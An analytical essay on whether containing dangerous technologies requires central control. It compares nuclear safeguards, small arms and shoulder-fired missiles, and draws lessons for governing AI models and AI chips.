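# Does containing a dangerous technology require central control? Weapons, dual-use goods and AI models that are small, portable and inert until used

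## The argument for controlling holders, and what it assumes

Governments can try to contain a dangerous technology by controlling the technology itself, the people and organisations that have it, or the materials and equipment it needs. They have tried all three, in different combinations, with nuclear weapons, shoulder-fired missiles, firearms, radioactive sources and encryption software, and they now face the same choice over AI models. People have long disagreed about whether containment needs a single body in charge. The answer depends partly on politics and partly on physical facts, such as how big the item is and whether anyone can see it working.

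A uranium enrichment plant and a rifle in a cupboard differ in nearly all of those respects. The plant raises the proportion of the uranium isotope that sustains a chain reaction, a little for reactor fuel and a great deal for a bomb. It stays on one site for years, nobody can move it overnight, and it needs specialised machinery that few firms make. Foreign governments can therefore often find it, but learning what it does is harder. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) quotes a US official who argued in 1967 that outsiders could often locate nuclear facilities unaided but could rarely tell what went on inside without inspecting them. Still, inspectors know where the plant is and can return to it the following year.

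Rifles have no equivalent site for inspectors to visit. The United Nations' *General and Complete Disarmament* (1997), the report of a panel of experts from 16 governments, observed that one person can carry a small arm, conceal it and keep it working with very little maintenance. By the panel's figures, at least 14 countries produced 35 to 50 million Kalashnikov-type assault rifles alone between 1945 and 1990. Even an inspector who found a rifle in a home would learn only that the household owns one, because a farmer's rifle looks the same as one that will later be used for murder.

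### The argument in steps

One line of reasoning runs from facts like these to a conclusion about where control has to attach. Call the dangerous thing the artefact, whether it is a weapon, a capsule of radioactive material, a program or a file. Call any person, company or state that has it, or can use it, the holder. Then:

1. The artefact is useful, so many holders have it lawfully, and a total ban would cost them something real.
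2. It is small, so a holder can hide it and move it.
3. It is inert until used: it does no harm, and gives little or no sign of its presence, until someone puts it to use. Possession therefore looks the same whatever the holder intends.
4. Whoever has the artefact can remove the safeguards that its maker built in.
5. Control must therefore attach to holders: who may have the thing, and on what conditions.

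This reasoning has some support from people who worked on small arms. Mitsuro Donowaki, the Japanese ambassador who chaired the United Nations panel, said in his *Statement by Ambassador Mitsuro Donowaki* that weapons so easy to make, obtain, use and transport are hard to bring under effective government control "even in developed countries". His panel also concluded that the size of a stockpile is a poor guide to danger, because large numbers of weapons under a responsible state's strict control need not lead to violence, while a small number elsewhere can destabilise a region.

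The argument favours controls on holders, one of three kinds of control. A control on the holder sets conditions for having or using the artefact, such as a licence, a background check, a storage rule, an inspection or liability for what goes wrong. A control on the artefact is a safeguard built into it, such as a coded lock on a warhead or an AI model's training to refuse harmful requests. Verfassungsblog's *Should Guns Be Able to Say No?* (2026), a legal essay, proposes an AI system that could stop a firearm from firing. A control on inputs restricts something people need to make or operate the artefact, such as fissile material, ammunition or AI chips.

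The claim about built-in safeguards is the weakest premise. Whether a holder can remove a safeguard depends on skill, time and access to the internal parts. A gun owner with a workshop may have all three, while a thief with a stolen warhead and soldiers on the way may have none. A customer who sends requests to a machine on another company's premises has no access to its internal parts. Because the claim can be true of some artefacts but not others, general reasoning can't settle it.

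The argument also has a gap, because its premises count against controlling the artefact but not against controlling its inputs. An input control is worth having where few can supply the input. Rifle ammunition does not meet that condition, though the inputs to other artefacts may. The United Nations panel pointed out that a gun is useless without suitable ammunition, and that mass-producing reliable modern cartridges takes precise industrial tools. But the panel assumed that all of the more than 70 countries then making small arms could also make the ammunition, and in many regions small workshops and individuals made a cruder product.

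A more awkward difficulty is that when an artefact is small and inert until used, its holder is hard to find too, and a licensing office deals only with people who apply. The argument therefore assumes that lawful use is valuable enough for most holders to come forward. It also assumes that bad actors get the artefact largely by diversion, in which it passes from a lawful holder to an unlawful one through theft, sale, loss or fraud. The evidence on small arms supports the second assumption fairly well. The United Nations panel listed theft, robbery and loss of legally held weapons among the ways in which criminals and armed groups acquire them, and it found that weapons from legal sales between governments often reach the illegal market through corrupt officials. Rules on lawful holders can thus affect unlawful ones indirectly, by closing the routes between them. This works only where some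 authority can enforce the rules, and the panel thought several of the worst-affected countries lacked one.

### Four properties and the controls they weaken

Durability and ease of copying, as well as portability and inertness, make these things hard to contain. Each property adds its own difficulty, and an artefact can have one without the others.

Portability mainly makes border checks harder, but it also hinders inspection. The United Nations panel blamed the arms trade's lack of transparency on how easily weapons can be hidden in transport, through smuggling, mislabelling, false documents and ships with bogus registration. Long, unguarded borders made the problem worse in West Africa. Inspectors at a fixed plant can compare it with what they saw on their last visit, but someone holding a portable item can drive it away before they arrive.

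Governments usually get early warning of a threat from signs such as a weapons test or a newly dug missile silo, but an artefact that is inert until used gives few such signs. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that AI systems pose this problem. Nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check independently. No comparable method can detect a harmful outcome from an AI system before it happens, and attempts to read the internal workings of neural networks have not yet produced evidence that experts generally would accept. This makes AI systems harder to inspect than rifles, because an inspector who finds a rifle at least knows what it can do.

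Stopping production of a durable artefact does little good, and recalling it is slow and incomplete. Most of the small arms in the conflicts that the United Nations was handling in 1997 were not new. Some governments had armed their own citizens during a war, and those citizens kept the weapons afterwards and could resell them at home or abroad. Arms left over from the wars in Mozambique and Angola contributed to crime in southern Africa. Cold war weapons still circulated in Central America despite several successful collection programmes. A recall depends on holders handing the artefact in, and if it lasts for decades, they have that long to sell it, lose it or leave it to their children.

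Copying makes recall close to meaningless. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) gives the example of a research paper, which anyone who has downloaded it can copy and reshare at virtually no cost, even if the original host takes it down. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, makes the same point about AI models that anyone can download, since nobody can revoke a download. Copying also defeats stocktaking, the simplest form of inspection and one of the most useful. Counting the rifles in an armoury will show that one has been stolen, but counting files won't show that a thief has copied one, because the owner still has the original.

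Computer chips are like rifles in this respect. Sastry and colleagues note that two users cannot have the same computing power at the same moment, and that whoever has the chip can shut others out by disconnecting it. Counting chips may therefore give people some control over AI models, which they cannot count.

### Acting at the moment of use

An old liberal objection to all of this is that an artefact nobody uses harms nobody, so the law can leave possession alone and punish misuse when it comes. John Stuart Mill made the case in *On Liberty* (1859), with poisons as his example. He thought the state would be right to prohibit the manufacture and sale of poison if people bought it only to commit murder, but people also want it for innocent and useful purposes. He was wary of prevention in general, because almost any liberty makes some crime easier, and a government that may forbid liberties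 for that reason may forbid nearly anything.

The Spectator's *Sale of Poisons*, a report of June 1857, describes a different answer, a bill before Parliament under which a shop could sell poison only to an adult, before a witness, on a certificate from a doctor, a clergyman or a magistrate. The seller would record the date and the buyer's name and address in a book. Earl Granville, who explained the bill to the Lords, put deaths from poison at 500 a year. Mill opposed making every buyer get a doctor's certificate because it would make poison expensive or unobtainable for people with good reasons to want it, but he approved of a register. So even Mill, the classic opponent of prevention, accepted a light control on the holder that gives the police a record and prevents almost nobody from buying.

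Mill also allowed the authorities to step in when they see someone "evidently preparing to commit a crime". That exception is less useful for an inert artefact, because someone preparing to commit a crime with a rifle may leave it where it is until they use it.

The objection is strongest where each misuse does limited harm and the offender survives, can be brought to court and fears prison. It weakens as the harm from a single use grows, because the number of failures a society can absorb then matters more than the quality of its courts. Its premise that unused weapons are harmless is also weak, since a weapon can lead others to arm without being fired. The United Nations panel agreed that accumulations of arms do not by themselves cause wars, but found that their availability makes wars longer and deadlier. It also found that availability feeds a cycle in which insecurity drives people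 to arm and their arming makes others less secure.

### Three meanings of centralisation

If control attaches to holders, somebody has to run it. "Centralisation" is an ambiguous term here because people use it for three different arrangements. Under central custody, one body, or very few, physically holds every copy of the artefact. Under central rules, many hold it, but one authority sets and enforces the conditions. Under concentrated supply, only a few actors make the artefact or one of its vital inputs. This creates a chokepoint, a stage of making, supply or use that few control and others find hard to bypass.

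A country can have any of these without the others. A country that licenses gun owners has central rules but nothing like central custody. Sastry and colleagues call the AI chip supply chain extremely concentrated, but the chips go to many buyers, who answer to different governments.

The political theorist Langdon Winner is usually cited for the view that some technologies need central control, and his argument shows how easily the meanings of "central control" are confused. Winner (1980) wrote in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* that the atom bomb demands "a centralized, rigidly hierarchical chain of command". He distinguished technologies that require a form of authority from those that are merely compatible with it, and conditions inside a technical system from conditions in the society around it. His claim about the bomb is that it requires authority inside the system, so whoever has a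 bomb needs a strict hierarchy around it. But several states can each maintain such a hierarchy, so the argument doesn't show that one body must own all the bombs.

Winner's other nuclear example, which is closer to the question, is a future in which power stations run widely on plutonium that thieves or terrorists might steal. He expected background checks, covert surveillance, wiretaps and informers to follow, for ordinary citizens as well as for workers in the industry. He cited a legal study by Russell Ayres that foresaw pressure for "a powerful central authority better able to enforce strict safeguards". This pressure comes from the difficulty of policing many holders, not from any proposal to gather all the plutonium in one place. Controls on holders, the supposed alternative to central control, can therefore create pressure for fairly severe central rules.

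Unlike the other two arrangements, concentrated supply can arise and lapse without anyone deciding on it. In a Cambridge dissertation, *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, Kembery (2024) argued that AI governance had come to rely on the large, visible computing clusters that leading models required, and that smaller, hidden and openly released models would escape such controls. He cited an estimate that the computing power a language model needed to reach a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months on average, with a range of 5.3 to 13 months. If that is even roughly right, a limit on chips still restricts the newest models, but any fixed level of capability eventually needs too little computing power for the limit to restrict it.

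### Why states can inspect some technologies and not others

Central rules are of little use if nobody can check compliance. The problem is worse between states because, as *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage et al., 2020) points out, no outside body can force a state to keep an arms control agreement. Each party has to satisfy itself that the others are complying.

Vaynman and Volpe try to explain why states manage this for some technologies and fail for others. They argue that the standard explanation, that the technology is dual-use (it has both ordinary and harmful uses), is incomplete because almost every military technology has a civilian counterpart, including the ones that states have successfully limited. They use two variables instead.

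Distinguishability is how easy it is to tell military from civilian activity. It depends on the technology's physical features, whether its military and civilian versions are developed separately, how and where each is deployed, and how fast someone could convert a civilian item into a weapon. A battleship looks different from a cargo ship, for example, but many military drones look just like civilian ones. An agreement needs more inspection when the technology is less distinguishable.

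Integration is how widely and deeply a technology is embedded in the armed forces and the civilian economy. The more integrated the technology, the more an inspection can reveal beyond what the treaty covers. An inspector in a nuclear plant learns little beyond the nuclear programme, while an inspector in a shipyard may see secrets unrelated to the treaty. States therefore face a trade-off between detecting violations and disclosing too much, and the two variables together determine how severe that trade-off is.

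| | Niche technology | Widely integrated technology |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell military from civilian | Few obstacles to agreement: long-range missiles after 1970 | Agreement possible with little or restricted inspection: warships, aircraft |
| Hard to tell military from civilian | Agreement possible if narrow in scope or backed by intrusive inspection: nuclear and chemical technology | A "dead zone" where agreement almost always fails: drones, cyber weapons, satellites after 1970 |

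They tested this on 24 military technologies, some of which changed category over time, making 29 cases in all. The most persuasive evidence comes from the technologies that changed category. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union tried to freeze their ballistic missiles. At the time, space rockets and missiles used the same boosters and launch sites, so the Americans wanted extensive inspections on the ground, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles sat in hardened silos, while space launchers had grown larger and flew from well-known sites. The Americans stopped asking for inspections, and the first limits on long-range missiles followed.

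Early military and civilian satellites were easy to tell apart, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 needed no verification clauses. The distinction became harder to draw once spacecraft could dock, because a craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. Three rounds of US-Soviet talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. The two governments did sign a missile treaty in June 1979, so it is hard to blame the failures on bad relations alone.

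The theory should be treated with some caution, because only two cases fall in the easiest category and five in the dead zone, and the researchers who proposed it also coded the cases. One dead-zone technology did get a treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, though the researchers consider it flawed because nobody could properly verify it. They left out components and support technologies, such as microprocessors and cryptography, because these are not weapons in themselves. The theory is also about states monitoring other states, so it classes modern firearms as easy to distinguish, which is reasonable for armies but doesn't help with a rifle kept at home. Inertness is a more extreme version of this problem for individual holders, because the same item can be lawful or unlawful.

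Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to land in the dead zone, because telling its uses apart would require access to the systems' inner workings, and states would fear what that access revealed. Their forecast concerns inspecting the systems themselves, whereas *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) considers counting an input. It suggests that verified accounts of specialised AI chips could support a treaty much as accounts of uranium do. It also identifies three gaps: chips have legitimate uses, so the checks would have to catch misuse at a late stage; nuclear practice offers no real model for verifying software; and nobody yet knows whether the amount of equipment to inspect would be small enough to keep the cost bearable.

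Where limits on a capability cannot work, Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states regulate behaviour instead and watch for the effects of what others do. This is close to Mill's position, and Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that it lets a state respond only after the damage is done.

### Four questions for each case

The argument for controlling holders thus depends on a set of claims that may be true of one technology and false of another. The answers to four questions show which technologies the argument fits.

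1. Who holds it? A handful of governments, a few thousand hospitals and millions of households call for different machinery, and it matters whether holders have a reason to make themselves known.
2. What is built in? A safeguard counts for as much as it would still be worth after a determined holder had spent a week alone with the thing.
3. What input does it need? The useful inputs are those that few can supply, that inspectors can count, and that the artefact will go on needing.
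4. Who is in charge? One body may have custody, or set the rules for many holders, or merely control a stage of supply that the others cannot do without, and in some cases nobody is in charge at all.

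## Nuclear weapons: central ownership proposed, shared rules adopted

In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed that a single international body own or manage every dangerous part of the nuclear industry. The proposal failed, and governments later agreed that states would keep their own plants and an international agency would check them. The American planners had considered relying on inspection and rejected it as hopeless, so the decades since have been a test of their reasoning.

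### Why the planners distrusted inspection

The plan came from five consultants to the US State Department: three business executives; David Lilienthal, who ran a federal power authority; and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the bomb. They set it out in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which historians usually call the Acheson-Lilienthal report. The consultants began by looking for an inspection system that would provide security, but concluded unanimously that inspecting nationally owned plants could not provide it.

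Control was difficult because peaceful and military nuclear work share many of the same steps. A reactor that supplies heat can also make plutonium, which can be used in other reactors or in bombs. If states could run such reactors with only a promise to keep the plutonium out of weapons, inspectors would have to judge the states' intentions.

That would take many inspectors. The consultants cited an estimate of 300 for a single diffusion plant, a type of uranium enrichment plant. These inspectors would have to check people as well as instruments and keep track of where scientists worked. The consultants doubted that able people would want a job auditing and looking for bad faith, and they compared the likely recruits with the men who had joined prohibition squads. An agency that only inspected would also fall behind the science, and its inspectors could not search intelligently for a factory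 that worked on a principle they had never heard of. Above all, inspection would leave national rivalry in place. A government that suspected its neighbour of cheating would have a strong reason to start its own secret programme.

The consultants proposed making the owner's purpose irrelevant. An Atomic Development Authority would own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium, run the refineries, enrichment plants and plutonium reactors, and do all research on atomic explosives. If anyone else opened a uranium mine, "the mere fact of their mining or possessing it becomes illegal", whatever they planned to do with the ore. Inspectors would then only need to show that a mine or plant existed. In Vaynman and Volpe's terms, they wanted to use law to make an indistinguishable technology distinguishable.

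This depended on uranium being the only natural substance that can sustain a chain reaction, and on rich deposits occurring, as the consultants understood it, only under special geological conditions. They conceded that control would be vastly harder if clay or iron could be used instead. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later considered a similar possibility in a thought experiment about easily made nuclear weapons.

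The monopoly would not have covered all nuclear activity. Nations and firms could still use radioactive tracers, run small research reactors and eventually operate some power stations, all under licence. The consultants expected about half of all atomic power to come from the authority's plants and thought the other half could be open to competition. They also wanted to spread the authority's plants and stockpiles among countries, so that no government would gain a decisive advantage by seizing those on its own soil.

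The plan also restricted the fuel itself. Licensed reactors would run on "denatured" uranium or plutonium, which contained added material that a government would have to remove before using the fuel in a bomb. The consultants thought that removing it would take complex installations, and that a state diverting the fuel from one power reactor might need two or three years to make a small number of weapons. They expected denaturing only to delay bomb-making, but the public seems to have thought it offered more protection than that. According to the Department of State press release *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), General Leslie Groves, the wartime head of the bomb project, had to convene a group of the project's scientists within weeks to assess how much safety denaturing offered.

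### What Baruch changed, and why the plan failed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, an adviser to several presidents, to present the plan to the United Nations. *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946) kept the authority but softened the demand for ownership. The authority could either own the dangerous plants or just manage them, and its form of control over uranium could vary from one deposit to another.

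Baruch was much tougher on punishment. According to the Department of Energy's official history, *Negotiating International Control*, the earlier plan deliberately left out enforcement because its drafters did not want to suggest that they mistrusted the Soviet Union. Baruch wanted certain and immediate penalties for offences such as possessing a bomb, separating bomb material or seizing one of the authority's plants, with no permanent member of the Security Council able to veto them. He argued that time would be short, because a state that seized a plant might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

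Baruch was right that a rule five powerful states can veto does not bind those five. But he was asking the Soviet Union to give up its veto in a body where most members leaned towards Washington, while the United States kept its bombs until the new system was working. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later by proposing the reverse order, in which states would ban the weapons first and discuss enforcement later.

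Time's *Atomic Age The Inflexibles* reported that three American allies, Britain, Canada and the Netherlands, had also complained about American inflexibility, and that only Australia and Brazil still backed Baruch's demand for an immediate showdown. The UN commission nevertheless adopted its report by ten votes to none on 30 December 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*). The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could still veto it in the Security Council.

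The Baruch Plan would probably have failed even without the quarrel over the veto. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on his files. In November 1946 he approved an offer of permanent international inspection, but only within the Security Council system. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up building a bomb. The Americans were demobilising their army and saw the bomb as their counterweight to Soviet troops in Europe, and Department of Energy historians found that Washington never considered concessions on the core of the plan. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call the failure "overdetermined", which seems right.

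The failure mainly shows how hard it is to create a central owner when one state already has the weapon and another is racing to get it. Nobody tried central ownership, so the failure is little evidence of whether it would have contained the bomb.

### Counting material in other people's plants

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, owns none of the plants it inspects. The main legal basis for its inspections is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970. Under the treaty, five states that had tested weapons before 1967 (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) may keep them but must negotiate towards disarmament. Every other member gives up nuclear weapons, accepts IAEA inspection and keeps the right to peaceful nuclear energy. Enforcement of these central rules is weak because the agency refers serious violations to the Security Council, where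 the veto that Baruch wanted to remove still applies.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, by Mauricio Baker, describes an inspection process that starts with each state declaring how much nuclear material it has and where it is. Inspectors then measure the material, compare the buildings with their declared layout, and rely on surveillance equipment while they are away.

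The agency judges losses against a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which it cannot exclude the possibility that someone could make a bomb. It sets this at 8 kilograms for plutonium, and at 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction, in highly enriched uranium. The accounting itself is simple:

missing material = (opening stock + receipts) − (shipments + closing stock)

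Suppose a plutonium store starts the year with 120 kilograms, receives 30 and ships 50. It should then hold 100. If inspectors measure only 91, 9 kilograms are missing, slightly more than a significant quantity. If the combined measurement error is about 1 kilogram, the inspectors can be confident that the gap is real, and the state has to explain it.

The same method works much less well in a large plant. A factory that separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year with a measurement error of 1 per cent has an error of 80 kilograms in its annual balance, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors could not detect a loss of 9 kilograms from that balance. They can balance the books more often and rely more on seals and cameras, but accounting alone can't rule out a significant loss from a large plant.

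An employee can exploit the same margin. In 1992 Leonid Smirnov, an engineer at a Russian nuclear plant in Podolsk, took home about 1.5 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium over several months. He took it in portions small enough to pass as normal production losses, and the police caught him by chance.

More seriously, Baker finds that the older inspection system, which concentrated on declared sites, repeatedly failed to detect secret ones, and that Iraq came close to building nuclear weapons despite it. The consultants had feared something similar in 1946. Governments later responded to these failures by strengthening the system. Under an Additional Protocol, which a state signs on top of its basic agreement, inspectors learn about more sites and can visit suspicious ones much more easily. They also act on tips from national intelligence agencies. Baker knows of no major failure by this stronger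 system, though he would not know of a well-hidden programme.

Many states have not accepted the stronger system, and the agency can take years to reach a conclusion about those that have. In the early 2020s, according to Hiroshima for Peace, the agency was satisfied that all nuclear material in 72 countries was in peaceful use, but for another 105 it could confirm this only for the material they had declared. The treaty's inspectors also inspect states without nuclear weapons most closely. In 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, the agency's conclusions about the five recognised nuclear powers covered only selected facilities, and those about India, Israel and Pakistan covered only the items under inspection.

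Inspectors cannot verify a country's nuclear material once they lose access to it, as happened in Iran. Just before Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, the agency estimated that the country had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, a short technical step from weapons grade. In November 2025 it reported that it had been unable to verify that stock since the attacks. The stock is in portable containers that somebody may have moved, so inspectors cannot easily resume their account of it. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, a comment for the think tank Chatham House, had counted Iran "thus far" among the agency's successes, a judgement that now looks dated.

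New START, the last treaty capping US and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor. Neither country had inspected the other's bases under it since 2020.

### Why control rests on plants and stores

The finished material is compact, with eight kilograms of plutonium metal taking up less than half a litre and 25 kilograms of uranium a little over one litre. In 1946, senators asked Oppenheimer what instrument would find a bomb hidden in a crate somewhere in a city, and he suggested a screwdriver, to open the crates. Border detectors have improved since then, but highly enriched uranium gives off little radiation, and a smuggler can choose a route with no detector.

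Afina and Lewis are right that nuclear materials have unique signatures and that inspectors can find tiny traces of them. This helps mainly in buildings where people have processed the material. Inspectors have to swab the right place, and customs officers face thousands of closed containers. Once material has left a plant unnoticed, it is nearly as hard to find as a rifle in a cupboard. States have therefore concentrated on the large installations that make the material and the guarded stores that hold it.

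The IAEA's incident and trafficking database counts cases of radioactive material getting out of control, but only those that governments notice and report. Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* gives the latest figures, which the agency released in March 2026. States reported 4,626 incidents between 1993 and 2025. Of these, 359 probably involved trafficking or malicious use, 68 per cent probably did not, and the rest were unclear. The annual number has fluctuated around 180 since 2007. The IAEA's total a year earlier was 4,390, so it added 236 incidents in the latest year, some of which may be late reports of older ones.

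Very few cases involve the materials used in nuclear bombs. Power Technology's *IAEA reports 189 nuclear and radioactive material incidents in 2019* gives a count of 290 cases of trafficking or malicious intent up to 2019, of which 12 involved enriched uranium and two involved plutonium. The low number is reassuring only if detection is good, which there is some reason to doubt. Only 32 of the 145 participating states reported the incidents from the year before the IAEA published its total of 4,390 incidents.

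The pattern of thefts supports the emphasis on stores. Of 730 thefts and attempted thefts since 1993, more than half took place during authorised transport, and the share rose to nearly 70 per cent in the past decade, according to Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026). Although these figures include ordinary radioactive sources, which travel far more than plutonium does, they still show that material is most vulnerable outside the building that protects it.

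### Locks, guards and the Soviet stocks

States also protect finished weapons themselves, most famously with the permissive action link, a lock that keeps a warhead unusable until someone enters the right code. President Kennedy ordered these locks in 1962 for American weapons stationed in Europe, where allied troops worked close to them and a coup or a rogue officer was a worry. The locks would give the owner time to recover a stolen weapon, but they would be less useful against a government that kept one for years and had its own weapons laboratories.

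The locks are also optional. Britain sends its missile submarines to sea without such codes and relies on the discipline of their crews.

Other precautions apply to the people who handle the weapons. Under the two-person rule, nobody may be alone with a warhead, and each of the two must know enough to recognise when the other does something wrong. The United States also vets staff who work with nuclear weapons and keeps checking their health, finances and conduct after hiring them. Even these strict controls on holders can fail. In August 2007 an American crew mistakenly flew six nuclear-armed cruise missiles across the country, and for about a day and a half nobody noticed that the warheads were missing from storage.

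The collapse of the Soviet Union in 1991 was a far larger test, because it left long-range nuclear weapons in four new countries: Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. The last three had sent all their warheads to Russia by the end of 1996. The United States paid for much of the transport, fencing and storage through a programme named after Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. In 1994 it also flew about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium out of a poorly protected site in Kazakhstan.

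This was voluntary central custody on a regional scale. It worked partly because Russia already had the launch codes and maintenance facilities, and partly because the other three countries received money and promises about their security. Russia broke its promises to Ukraine in 2014 and again in 2022, so governments now asked to give up weapons in exchange for assurances have reason to doubt them.

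### The Khan network

Supply controls failed most seriously with enrichment equipment. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporting countries then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group and agreed on lists of goods that needed special licences. They were trying to limit the spread of enrichment plants by controlling the specialised parts those plants need.

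Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, got around the shared rules. In the 1970s he worked in the Netherlands for a subcontractor to a European enrichment company. He took home designs for gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it, and knowledge of who supplied the parts. Pakistan used both to build its own bomb. Khan and his associates then sold the technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. They bought components from firms in several countries, and many of those firms could plausibly claim not to know the final customer. They had other components made in a workshop in Malaysia and sent shipments through Dubai. The network collapsed after October 2003, when Western governments stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya.

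Khan began with an ordinary diversion, walking out with documents he had lawful access to as an employee. His network could then copy them for every new customer. The network also showed that a chokepoint lasts only until someone can set up a new supplier, since a decent machine shop with good drawings could make many of the parts. In 2004 the Security Council responded by requiring every state to make such trade illegal, which closed some gaps in national law but did not recover the drawings.

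The case also shows the limits of copying. Libya spent years and a great deal of money buying from the network but still had no working enrichment plant by 2003. Iran and North Korea, which had more engineers, got much further. Buyers with a design still needed uranium, electricity and the skill to run thousands of delicate machines at once, and governments were able to slow or expose buyers at each of those points.

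### Nine nuclear-armed states

In March 1963 Kennedy said he feared that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975. There are nine today: the five that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises, India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined it, and North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006. South Africa built six weapons and dismantled them before joining the treaty in 1991.

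This is a much better outcome than well-informed people expected, but inspectors and export lists deserve only part of the credit. Supply controls could not have stopped West Germany or Japan for long, because both had the industry to build what they needed. Both also had an American security guarantee and strong domestic reasons to abstain. South Korea and Taiwan began weapons work but stopped, largely at the insistence of the United States, which they depended on for their defence. Sweden gave up its programme in the 1960s after deciding that the cost and the strategic risk were too high. Most other countries never seriously tried to build nuclear weapons.

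The controls matter more for determined states with weaker industries and no great-power protector, such as Iraq, Libya and Iran. For them, a restriction on centrifuge parts delays the programme by years, which gives other governments time to find it and negotiate, apply sanctions or attack. The treaty also supports restraint, because a state has less reason to build a bomb if it believes its neighbour isn't building one, and inspection is a large part of why it might believe that. So restraint and controls are not fully separate explanations, and no one can say precisely how much credit each deserves.

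The planners of 1946 were too pessimistic about inspection, which has worked tolerably well in most countries most of the time, even with national ownership. But they were right that a state with its own enrichment plant remains close to a bomb whatever it has promised, and that an inspector who looks only at declared buildings will miss the others. The regime has also depended on most governments not wanting the weapon badly enough to cheat, a factor the planners' argument left out.

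### Whether the regime is a model for AI

Baker makes the most developed case for borrowing from nuclear inspection. He confines it to the training of AI models on large numbers of specialised chips, and argues that states have already managed difficulties similar to those an AI treaty would face. For example, companies and governments might object to revealing where their data centres are, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear missiles were based. He roughly estimates that the direct costs of inspection would be no higher than the costs states already accept for nuclear safeguards. He also notes that every strong nuclear inspection system grew out of a weaker one, and suggests starting with limited AI inspections that governments could extend if they became more worried.

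His optimism depends on somebody first developing secure and affordable ways for inspectors to check what chips are doing without seeing a company's data or software. It also depends on states caring enough about AI security to accept intrusive inspections, and in 2023 he thought they cared much less about it than about nuclear weapons.

Afina and Lewis reject the model. They argue that bomb-makers need certain materials, whereas AI is essentially software, has countless uses and is spreading through all of society. They would prefer a regulator like the US Food and Drug Administration to oversee the release of AI products in stages, along with an international scientific panel like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

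Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, accept that advanced chips are a finite physical input and that the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's computing power. But they see few other similarities between AI and nuclear weapons. Private firms built 51 notable AI models in 2023 and governments built two, so governments lack the monopoly on skill and equipment that they once had over the bomb. Klyman and Piliero prefer agreements about conduct, such as the 1972 US-Soviet agreement on naval incidents, which restricted dangerous manoeuvres but not the ships themselves. They also want rivals to share safety devices, as they say the Americans did with coded warhead locks. Sharing locks makes sense even between enemies, because each side is safer when the other's weapons are harder to steal or launch without authorisation.

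The nuclear regime has never had a clear line between peaceful and military work to enforce, which weakens one of their objections. They maintain that a hard line does exist, and that reprocessing spent fuel to extract plutonium has no peaceful purpose. But France reprocesses fuel for its power stations, and the consultants of 1946 rejected simple inspection because the two kinds of work overlap so much. The regime works by counting a material that is hard to make and impossible to copy, so the lack of a clear boundary between good and bad AI does not by itself rule out a similar approach.

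Copying is a much harder problem. A trained model's files can be copied, as could Khan's drawings, which the nuclear regime never managed to recall. Khan's customers still needed a large plant to use the drawings, but someone with a model's files needs only enough hardware to run it, which is far less than the developer needed to train it.

Zaidi and Dafoe add a reason to expect less restraint with AI. A nuclear power gains little from more weapons once it can be sure of retaliating after an attack, but they see no obvious point at which more capable AI stops being worth having. Inspectors would also have a less stable threshold to work with. The amount of plutonium in a significant quantity depends on physics, and the agency has used the same figure for decades. Kembery estimates that an equivalent figure for computing power would be out of date within a year.

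## Shoulder-fired missiles: what happens when the holder collapses

Nuclear controls work mainly at the large plants where states make bomb material. Shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles are much harder to contain at the factory, because manufacturers in more than 20 countries have made over a million of them since the late 1960s, according to *Missing Missiles* (2015), a study by the Swiss research centre Small Arms Survey. A typical weapon consists of a guided missile in a launch tube, a battery and a launcher called a gripstock. Most are under two metres long and weigh less than 20 kilograms when assembled, so a smuggler can hide one on the back seat of a car.

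The argument for controlling who holds a weapon fits shoulder-fired missiles closely. Armies have a good reason to own them and can store them for decades, and a missile in a crate looks the same whether its owner means to defend an airfield or attack an airliner. Unlike rifles, they have no ordinary civilian use, so nearly all lawful holders are governments, which are few and easy to find. In 2004 the US Government Accountability Office estimated that 500,000 to 750,000 existed and that governments had lost control of about 1 per cent, or 5,000 to 7,500 missiles. The estimate is rough and old, and many governments' stocks have changed a great deal since.

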